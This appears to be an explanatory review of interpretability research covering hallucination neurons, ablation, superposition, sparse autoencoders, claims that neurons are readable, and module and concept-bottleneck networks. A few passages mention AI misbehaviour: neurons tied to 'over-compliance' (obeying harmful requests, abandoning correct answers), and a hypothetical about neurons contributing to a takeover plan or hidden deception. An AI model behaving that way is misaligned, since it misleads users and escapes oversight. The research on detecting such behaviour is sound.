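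A similar argument has arisen over hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models each trivia question ten times and kept the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. They trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from as few neurons as possible, and it needed less than 0.1% of them. For Gemma-3-4B, it classified 76.9% of trivia answers correctly as right or wrong, compared with 62.0% when using the same number of random neurons.

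To test whether the neurons that predict hallucinations also affect the models' behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful requests. The rates of these behaviours rose by an average of about 3 percentage points per unit of the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, though some models' rates rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. But they report no comparison with scaling random neurons, so it's unclear how much of the change came from disturbing the models in general.

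Two studies from 2026 included that comparison and found tiny effects. Vaddi and Vaddi selected neurons separately for six subjects, including law, finance and science, and scaled them in three models. Setting the neurons to zero changed the rate of hallucination in the same subject by a statistically insignificant 0.19 percentage points. Tripling their activations changed it by 0.06 points, and scaling random neurons had almost no effect. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are useful as markers of hallucination but don't control it. They measured false answers, while Gao and colleagues measured compliance, so both results could be right.

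Cavus and colleagues selected nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B and seven in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model. They compared switching them off with switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers:

| Model and questions | Accuracy, unchanged | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

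The evidence only weakly supports Cavus and colleagues' interpretation of this as a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. On trivia, switching off random neurons loses 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the selected neurons, and the significance test compares the selected neurons with the unchanged model, not with the random ones. The drop is also unexpected, because switching off neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy. One possible reason is that the test counts refusals as wrong, so a model that refused more often would score lower.

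Redundancy may explain why the effects are so small. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected. A classifier that must use few neurons tends to pick one from each correlated group more or less arbitrarily. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, the classifier picked partly different neurons each time. But correlated neurons can't necessarily substitute for one another, and testing whether they do would require switching off whole correlated groups.

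Larger sets of neurons may have larger effects. Cavus and colleagues cite work on "safety neurons" in which intervening on about 5% of neurons restored 90% of a model's safety behaviour. By comparison, nine neurons are less than 0.003% of those in Gemma 3 4B.

### Ablating everything outside a circuit

Researchers also use ablation to evaluate circuits, including circuits traced through individual neurons. They keep the circuit, replace the signals from everything outside it and compare the output with that of the intact model. Here, "faithfulness" measures how closely the two outputs match.

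In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues reported that the faithfulness score can rank the worse of two equally large circuits above the better one. For most tasks, they defined the better circuit as the one that more often gives the same answer as the intact model on new prompts. If circuit A agrees with the model on 95 of 100 prompts and circuit B on 90, the score still favours B when B's probabilities are closer to the model's on average.

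The researchers compared circuits that four automatic search methods had found for four tasks in pretrained language models. With resampling, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Across all methods, this happened in 18.0% of pairs with resampling, 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation. With resampling, the circuits wrongly ranked higher were only about 1–2 percentage points worse on average. But in a separate test on comparing years, which used circuits the researchers had altered themselves, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the circuits wrongly ranked higher were 25.5 points worse on average.

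Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replaced signals, which change the inputs that the circuit's parts receive. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, and it also worked on new prompts. This is good evidence that the replacement values can determine which circuit looks better, but weaker evidence that restoring signals makes rankings more accurate. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and such a search might also reverse some correct rankings. Their standard for the better circuit also relies on resampling, so the problem they describe affects it too.

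### Does a real effect make the label right?

Suppose a unit is labeled "snow", and removing the unit makes the network worse at recognizing ski resorts. This would happen if the unit detected snow, but also if it responded to white ground or to pine trees on a slope, because ski resorts usually have those too. The ablation therefore shows that the unit matters for recognizing ski resorts, but not that it detects snow.

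To choose between the labels, a researcher needs cases where they predict different results. Removing the unit might also make the network worse at recognizing salt flats if the unit responds to any white ground, but it should not if the unit responds only to snow. Researchers also need to test descriptions of a unit's effects, for example with intervention scoring.

A label can also be right when an ablation has no effect, as "equal to x" is for both units in the two-unit network.

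## Is the single neuron the right thing to explain?

Most of the methods so far work on either a neuron or an SAE feature, so researchers must choose between them. For several years they mostly chose features, because neurons seemed to mix unrelated meanings. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an American interpretability startup, argued that this was a mistake and that most neurons in large language models are readable as they are. There is good evidence that neurons are useful units for studying a model, but weaker evidence that most of them have a single meaning, partly because that depends on what counts as a single meaning.

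### Why many researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known evidence against explaining networks neuron by neuron is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues described it in *Zoom In*, along with a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata, a coauthor, writes that they took this to mean the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons, where later neurons could retrieve it.

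*What are polysemantic neurons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a way to test whether a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is detecting a feature they share, such as sleekness. If it detected sleekness, images generated to excite it should include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. According to the post, researchers ran experiments like this and found only cats and cars.

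Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

### Storing three features in two numbers

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from an ideal image classifier in which each neuron responds to one feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Superposition, in which features have overlapping directions in activation space, would explain why real networks fall short of this ideal. A network can still tell such features apart if they rarely occur together.

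Suppose a layer has only two numbers in which to store three features. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, and space the arrows 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

An input is stored as the sum of its active features' arrows. The dot product of this stored point with a feature's arrow is used to check for that feature. Each arrow's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the other two. The −0.5 is interference, which a ReLU removes by turning negative numbers into zero.

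| Active features | Stored point | Results for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a single active feature perfectly. When two are active, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are active, the arrows cancel and it recovers nothing. The scheme therefore works only if the features are rarely active together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 3% of inputs have at least one active feature but about 0.03% have more than one.

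The first of the two stored numbers is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so it responds to all three features without clearly identifying any of them, although the two numbers together identify them well. Storing more features in the same space increases the risk of confusion. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. If "dog" and "heart" are active together, the network might treat the result as "apple".

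In the example with three arrows, the ReLU acts on the results of the three checks, not on the two stored numbers, so these numbers are more like entries in the residual stream than like MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks this distinction matters because she believes a typical transformer uses something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. She also doubts that correcting the resulting errors would be worthwhile. Finally, VPD, Goodfire's method for breaking up a model's weights, finds fewer active components in MLP blocks than there are neurons. If she is right, one can accept superposition in the residual stream and still explain neurons one at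 a time.

However, neurons also show signs of superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a feature of the input from a model's activations, and limited each probe to a fixed number of neurons. If a probe with one neuron does about as well as a probe with many, that neuron probably carries the feature. In early layers, small combinations of neurons seemed to represent many features in superposition. In middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single feature. A probe can't confirm that such a neuron responds to nothing else, but the results suggest that whether the single neuron is the right thing to explain depends on the layer.

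### Other reasons why a neuron can look mixed

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as something researchers observe and superposition as one of several explanations for it. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and stores only two features, along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the layer has room for both features without interference. Yet the first neuron activates at 0.71 for either feature, so it would look polysemantic.

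A neuron may also have one meaning that the observer doesn't recognize. A commenter on that post imagines a neuron that becomes more active when a physical system gets warmer or when two gases mix. Someone who had never heard of entropy, which increases in both cases, would conclude that the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

### What sparse autoencoders add, and what they cost

If a layer stores features in overlapping directions, one solution is to learn the directions. An SAE does this in two steps. Its encoder turns the layer's activations x into a longer list of feature activations f, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

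f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

W_dec contains one arrow for each feature, W_enc contains the weights that detect the features, and both b's are constants. In the basic design, training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ · (sum of the entries in f)

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activations so that only a few features are active at a time, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

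Suppose an SAE uses the three arrows from the example above as both its encoder and decoder weights, with all constants at zero. When only A is active, the SAE reconstructs the point exactly. When A and B are both active, it gives each an activation of 0.5 and reconstructs (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87), a squared error of 0.25. A larger SAE could learn a fourth arrow for "A and B together" and, with suitable encoder weights, reconstruct this point exactly with one active feature. Its loss would be lower, even though the original layer stores only three features. The features an SAE finds therefore depend partly on its size.

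In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, SAE features were much easier to interpret than neurons. The typical feature scored 12 out of 14, compared with 0 for the typical neuron. But SAEs also have several drawbacks.

SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, and even a small error can matter. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argues that loss should be read on a logarithmic scale because it falls slowly as training compute grows. Suppose loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by only 3.4%. If replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction raises the loss by 5%, the model does only as well as one trained with 38% of the compute. In the discussion, another participant agreed that this drop in performance is real and easy to overlook, but thought SAEs could still be useful and that researchers should judge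 them by their results on practical tasks.

Features can also differ from one SAE to another. Training starts from random weights, and several sets of feature directions may fit the activations about equally well. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams' maps of the same model disagreed, but gives no figures. It adds that features that had seemed clear often turned out to be vaguer. For example, a feature apparently about God might also be active on any text that inspires awe. Arora and colleagues mention two related problems: splitting, in which one feature becomes several narrower ones, and absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a broader one should cover.

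Finally, an SAE is a second model, and an accurate description of one of its features may not describe anything the original network uses. The high scores for SAE features of random networks show that this is a practical concern. SAEs also make it harder to study how a model changes during training, because someone has to train or adapt an SAE for each stage.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

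Arora and colleagues questioned the belief that circuits made of neurons would be too large, a common reason for using SAEs to trace circuits. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and "has" to "have" after "The secretary near the cars".

They measured the difference between the scores of the two verbs, then replaced the activations of everything outside a circuit with their averages. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the original difference that remains. Completeness uses the same calculation after removing the circuit itself, so the ideal value is 0. If the whole model gives a difference of 4, the circuit alone gives 3.8 and the rest of the model alone gives 0.4, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.1. (This assumes that the difference is 0 when all activations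 have been replaced.)

One of two changes that shrank circuits of neurons was to use the neurons' own activations, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier studies had instead compared SAE features with the entries in an MLP block's output, which, unlike neurons, are not privileged axes.

The second change was a better way of choosing neurons. Removing every neuron in turn would take too long, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect with an attribution score:

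attribution = (activation on this input − activation on the changed input) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the difference between the verbs' scores changes as the neuron's activation rises. If the activation is 3 for the plural subject and 1 for the singular, and the gradient is 0.2, the attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. In a deep network the gradient can change with the activation, so the usual method, integrated gradients, averages it over several intermediate activations. This took ten backward passes through the network in this study. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear operations with linear approximations fitted to the current input, and needs only one backward pass.

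With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful and complete, roughly as good as circuits made of SAE features. The researchers chose these neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each type of sentence and tested them on 40 others. They also traced a harder task, in which the model must work out which state a city is in before naming the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and steering them changed the answer.

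This is good evidence that a researcher doesn't need an SAE to find a small circuit. It is weaker evidence that the neurons in the circuit are readable, because a circuit could consist of 200 polysemantic neurons. The main test also used simple sentence templates and mean ablation, which Geng and colleagues found can rank circuits wrongly.

### Is the cat-and-car neuron a V-shape neuron?

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that the field's main examples of superposition were misunderstandings. He looked again at the images for neuron 4e:55 and, in a passage quoted in Zvi's *I Can See Everything*, suggested that they show a single thing, a V shape. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. He adds that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

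He has some evidence for this interpretation. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Hindustan Times reports that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The earlier check for a shared feature had failed to find evidence like the pool table and the train. This evidence would be stronger if Cammarata had predicted the neuron's responses, since it's easier to find a common theme in images one has already seen.

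Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This makes the claim more modest. A simple drawing of a V should excite the neuron about as much as a cat's face does if the neuron responds only to the shape, and less if it also responds to fur or headlights. Similar drawings provided some of the best evidence about the curve detectors, and they could show how much of this neuron's activation the V shape explains.

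Cammarata also rejects the circuit that seemed to store a car feature among dog neurons. He says that no later neuron uses the combination and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition. On this account, a neuron first learns one thing during training and then extends step by step to related things. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then also detected "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

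Zvi quotes another example, in which a neuron in a large language model was active mainly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The Base64 strings contained "pr" words when decoded, as did the Bengali text when translated.

Superposition and recursive generalization lead to different predictions about small networks. If networks combine unrelated features in one neuron when they have too few neurons, smaller networks should have more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones did not. A large network had separate neurons for many kinds of car, while a smaller one had a single neuron for cars in general. This is a more direct argument against superposition than any single neuron could provide, but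 it concerns image networks and depends on his judgement of which features are related.

A chain of associations can connect almost anything, so "related" needs a limit. How a neuron's meanings are related also matters in practice. An engineer who knows only that a neuron detects "iy" won't predict its response to "do it yourself", and will need a description with at least two parts. Cammarata accepts that a neuron can have two or three grouped meanings, but claims that the grouping makes sense, so one can study the neuron without first training another model to untangle it.

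### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand about 2–4%. The automated project that he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. But these figures differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

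| | 2023 | 2026, same network | 2026, newer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject network | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Units counted | neurons | neurons | neuron poles |
| Standard | the project's most generous measure of interpretability | one main meaning | one main job |
| Result | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

The middle column, from Hindustan Times, is the most useful comparison. Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Since the network hadn't changed, the increase from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. A difference between the networks can explain at most the remaining 20 points, from 70% to 90%. Zvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

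Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles can also raise the figure. If a neuron's positive activations are all about Colorado and its negative ones are all about cooking, each pole has a single meaning even though the neuron has two.

In some small samples that Cammarata examined closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. He says the exact percentage depends on the layer, how one counts weak activations, and what one considers a single thing. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations also cover other voyages and the technology of the time, such as steam engines. Lowering the threshold therefore broadens the description, though in his experience it mostly adds related things.

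Tools can also make a neuron look more polysemantic than it is. Some apparently unrelated activations of the *Titanic* neuron occurred where the next word was "boat", and the researchers' tool didn't detect this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, but he included one because early readers of the essay wanted at least a rough number.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Independent raters could test this objection by labeling a random sample of neurons and random mixtures of neurons, using a definition fixed in advance and without knowing which were which. This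 control matters because the BERT annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study found patterns in random mixtures about as often as in single units.

### What the companion paper tested

On 10 November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a technical paper to accompany the essay. They conclude, more cautiously than the essay's title suggests, that some neurons are polysemantic and that a typical neuron's important activations serve a few functions that a short description can cover.

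The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token.

#### Sparsity

To find out how many neurons matter at once, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest activations to zero on each token and measured the rise in the model's loss. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations, or 7.8%, and left the shared expert unchanged. The loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai describes the procedure in more detail.

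Tigges and colleagues report that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Removing the other 94% did much less damage than would be expected if they carried essential information. This supports concentrating on strong activations.

But the logarithmic argument against SAEs also applies here. Under the same assumption about loss and compute, a 2.9% rise in loss would make the model perform like one trained with about 56% of the compute. The weak activations may matter little for understanding what a neuron mainly does, but someone who needs a complete account of the model can't ignore them.

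#### Modes

For each strong activation, the researchers traced a subcircuit made up of the earlier neurons that drove the activation and the later neurons that used it. They then grouped similar subcircuits into modes. Each mode is therefore a function the neuron performs, and texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode.

One Llama neuron adds "John" to answers about both password cracking and the fourth Gospel. It has two meanings if we group the texts by subject, but it might have only one if we group them by how later neurons respond to its activation.

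Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. Some had more, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. This approach directly answers the role question, which most descriptions don't address. But it shares a weakness with the methods that group texts, since the number of modes depends partly on how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one.

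A good method may also find a few tidy modes in almost anything, so Tigges and colleagues use random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, as baselines. Short lists of modes are evidence that neurons are the right units to explain only if neurons do better than these mixtures. Single channels did do better than mixtures when Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's axes.

#### Descriptions

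AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The researchers then tested whether another model could use a description in three ways:

- **Predict whether the neuron fires.** The judge model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate the neuron from random text.
- **Simulate its activations.** In the range of strong activations, the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
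- **Write texts that activate it.** The texts made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is less impressive if the neuron is rarely active. If the neuron fires on 1% of passages, and the judge correctly classifies about 95% of both the passages where it fires and those where it doesn't, only 16% of the passages the judge labels as activating actually activate the neuron.

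The simulation test is more informative because it uses the model's own output. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.10 and the best possible repair would undo 0.08 of this. A score of 73% then means the simulated activations undo about 0.058. This is a demanding test of a description, but it covers only strong activations, so it doesn't show what the description leaves out elsewhere.

Passing the third test shows that a description names something that strongly excites the neuron. Like other tests on generated inputs, it can't reveal a second meaning that the description omits. If a neuron responds to both Colorado and tornadoes, a description that mentions only Colorado could still pass.

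Together, these tests are a considerable improvement on judging descriptions by top-activating examples. They cover one model, and the researchers work for the company promoting the approach, so a replication by another group would strengthen the evidence a lot.

### Do larger models use more neurons at once?

The sparsity result comes from a single model. On 28 November 2026, inneratom-ai published measurements on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. This is a weak source because it is a pseudonymous group's first post on the forum LessWrong, and it had attracted no comments and almost no votes. But its question is good, and other researchers could easily repeat the measurements.

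The group measured how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

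Larger models use a smaller fraction of their neurons on each token, but explaining them through their neurons still means accounting for more neurons in total. The 286,000 neurons preserve nearly everything the model does with a token, whereas the 200 in Arora and colleagues' circuits were enough to choose between two forms of a verb, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

inneratom-ai also found that the model Goodfire tested looks less sparse when one includes the shared expert. Under Goodfire's rule, it keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all of the neurons together brings this down to 12% for the same rise in loss.

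The router may also make neurons look more selective. If it sends mostly tokens about chemistry to one expert, the neurons there will seem to specialize in chemistry, even if they would respond to many other things. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping tokens with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as grouping them with the router did. The group hasn't tested this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. The group is planning a labelling study to check the 90% estimate.

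### Would readable neurons make a readable network?

Even if most neurons have one main job, researchers may still not understand the network. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He also thinks the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic impression of the field. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's estimate measure different things, so both could be right, just as someone could label 90% of a machine's parts without being able to explain how it works.

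The same summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. That was fair for its claims about language models in October, when the essay offered only a preliminary audit. The companion paper has since provided tests, but they mostly concern single neurons and don't show that explaining a whole model has become manageable.

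Nanda's objection about combinations is harder to answer. Hindustan Times reports his worry that a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. Each neuron's label would be correct but would not indicate the danger. As with ablation, there are too many combinations to check them all. Head Topics also reports him saying that full understanding requires explaining how neurons connect into circuits.

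Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(p + s − 1), where p is 1 for pointed objects, s is 1 for socks, and both are otherwise 0. It is active only when p and s are both 1. A researcher who explained every neuron would reach this one and could see from its weights which earlier neurons drive it. This is roughly why Cammarata thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than searching it for deception. Zvi quotes him as saying that the surrounding explanations constrain each new one.

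Explaining single neurons works best if each important combination of neurons feeds into a neuron of its own. A behaviour may instead depend on small contributions from hundreds of neurons, as researchers found when they replaced groups of neurons in GPT-2 XL. No single neuron's label would then reveal the behaviour. According to Newsroom America, Cammarata accepts that his results are not a full solution and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

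## Can a network be built from parts with assigned meanings?

Interpreting a trained network is hard partly because nobody chose what its units stand for. Researchers can instead choose the meanings first and train the parts to match. Neural module networks assign meanings to small networks, and concept bottlenecks assign them to single units. But if the parts are trained only to produce the right final answer, a part can end up doing something quite different from what its designers intended.

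### Assembling a network for each question

A neural module network answers questions about a picture by assembling a new network for each question from small reusable networks called modules. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) introduced the idea in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*. Their system runs a standard grammar parser on the question and reduces the result to a short expression, so "What color is the truck?" becomes color(truck). Fixed rules then turn the expression into a layout, which specifies which modules to use and how to connect them.

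Andreas and colleagues named their modules attend, re-attend, combine, classify and measure. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) introduced the names find, relocate and count, and replaced the parser with a network that learns to predict layouts. Some of their modules, including find and relocate, output an attention map, a grid with one number for each region of the picture. A high number marks the region as relevant.

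For "How many red things are left of the cube?", a suitable layout is

count(and(relocate[left of](find[cube]), find[red]))

Suppose the picture shows five objects in a row. If every module does its job perfectly, these are the maps:

| Module | What it receives | Red ball | Blue ball | Red cylinder | Green cube | Red ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| find[cube] | picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
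| relocate[left of] | picture, map from find[cube] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| find[red] | picture | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| and | the last two maps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The "and" module takes the smaller of the two numbers at each position. The "count" module then uses learned weights to turn the last map into a score for every possible answer, and "2" should score highest. If the answer is wrong, a person can look through the maps for the step that failed.

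However, the training examples include the right answers but not the right maps. If find[cube] marked the two red things left of the cube, and relocate passed this map on unchanged, the "and" module would still produce 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the answer would still be 2. Training on answers alone therefore does not favour the intended division of labour.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that they named each module after its potential function and did not restrict its behaviour during training. *Visual Coreference Resolution in Visual Dialog using Neural Module Networks* (2018), which reuses their modules, repeats the caveat. In the original system, the modules may also not explain the whole answer, because Andreas and colleagues combined the modules' prediction with that of a separate network that receives only the question. That network can predict that a bear is brown without any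 information from the picture.

### Do the modules do what their names say?

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured "module-wise faithfulness", or how closely each module's output matches what a person would expect from its name. They supplied correct layouts so that parsing mistakes wouldn't count against the modules.

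The image task was to decide whether a sentence correctly describes two pictures. An object detector proposes boxes, and each module gives every box a probability. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should select. The researchers counted a box as selected if its probability was above 0.5, and as correct if its IoU with an expert's box was also above 0.5, then calculated F1. Because the detector misses some objects, even perfect modules could score at most 0.89.

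| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count discounts overlapping and unlikely boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with irrelevant words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with find and filter trained beforehand | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

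The most accurate module network was also the least faithful. Its count module had access to the objects' visual features, so it could perform the other modules' tasks. In one example, the find module gave meaningless probabilities for most boxes, yet the count module still gave the correct number, three.

A count module that only adds up probabilities can't compensate in this way, so training has to improve the earlier modules. But simple addition can count an object that isn't there, because twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one. The third design in the table avoids this mistake with fewer than 300 adjustable numbers and no access to the visual features.

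The words a module receives also affect whether it does its assigned job. In filter[red](find[car]), find should locate all the cars and filter should keep the red ones. But a transformer's representation of "car" also contains information from the neighbouring word "red", so find may locate only the red cars and leave filter with nothing to do. In one case, find[llamas] selected no llamas, presumably because the sentence also mentioned eating and the llamas weren't eating. Hiding the irrelevant words fixed this. The last change was to pretrain find and filter on another dataset with labelled boxes.

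Together, these changes raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47, still only about half of what was possible, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Faithfulness improved from 0.12 to 0.52 for find but fell from 0.27 to 0.21 for relocate, perhaps because relocate often has to select small objects that are hard to annotate. The final network did much better on common objects than on rare ones, with a score of 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins.

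For questions about a text, each module spreads a total probability of 1 over the tokens of a passage. The researchers marked the correct spans for 215 questions and calculated

error = −(sum of the logarithms of the probability on each correct span)

If a module should select two spans and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the error is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. The lowest possible error is 1.39, when each span gets 0.5.

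Training the modules for numbers and dates on the correct outputs lowered the average error from 11.2 to 6.5. Modules without this training also improved, and the network's score on the questions rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7, so faithfulness doesn't always reduce performance. But removing a catch-all module, which answered without intermediate steps, lowered the error from 9.5 to 6.9 and the score from 63.5 to 60.8.

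Too few modules can also be a problem. Without a module that picks the largest number, find[touchdown] has to select the longest touchdown instead of all of them. Removing the sorting and comparison modules raised the error from 6.5 to 8.4.

The evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules cope better with new combinations of steps. On images, the least faithful network tended to do best on new combinations. On text, the researchers trained networks on questions about maximums and tested them on questions about minimums. Directly training the modules' outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3.

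### Concept bottlenecks and correction by hand

A concept bottleneck assigns meanings to single hidden units. It splits a network into two parts:

y = f(g(x))

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) revived an older two-part design for modern networks. The first part, g, turns the input x into one value for each named concept. The second part, f, predicts the class y from those values alone. Training requires examples that people have labelled with both the class and the concepts.

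Suppose the task is to recognize cardinals, and f calculates

score = 3 × red wings + 2 × black mask + 1 × crest − 4

For a photograph taken in poor light, g gives 0.2 for red wings, 0.9 for a black mask and 0.8 for a crest. The score is 0.6 + 1.8 + 0.8 − 4 = −0.8, which corresponds to a 31% chance that the bird is a cardinal. A birdwatcher can see that the wings are red and sets that value to 1. The score rises to 1.6 and the chance to 83%.

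Koh and colleagues found that bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary networks and that corrections of this kind made them substantially more accurate. A correction is similar to steering, but its target value comes from the concept's label. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes newer bottleneck models in which correcting one concept also adjusts related ones, so confirming red wings could also raise the value for a red tail. It also describes a way to convert a layer of a trained network into a bottleneck using a small set of examples with labelled concepts.

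Training can combine the two parts in three ways, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains:

- Joint training adjusts f and g together to predict both the concepts and the class.
- Sequential training fits g first, then trains f on g's outputs.
- Independent training fits f on the human concept labels, so f sees g's outputs only once training is over.

The choice affects whether a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't mention.

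### How 0.91 and 0.93 can identify the class

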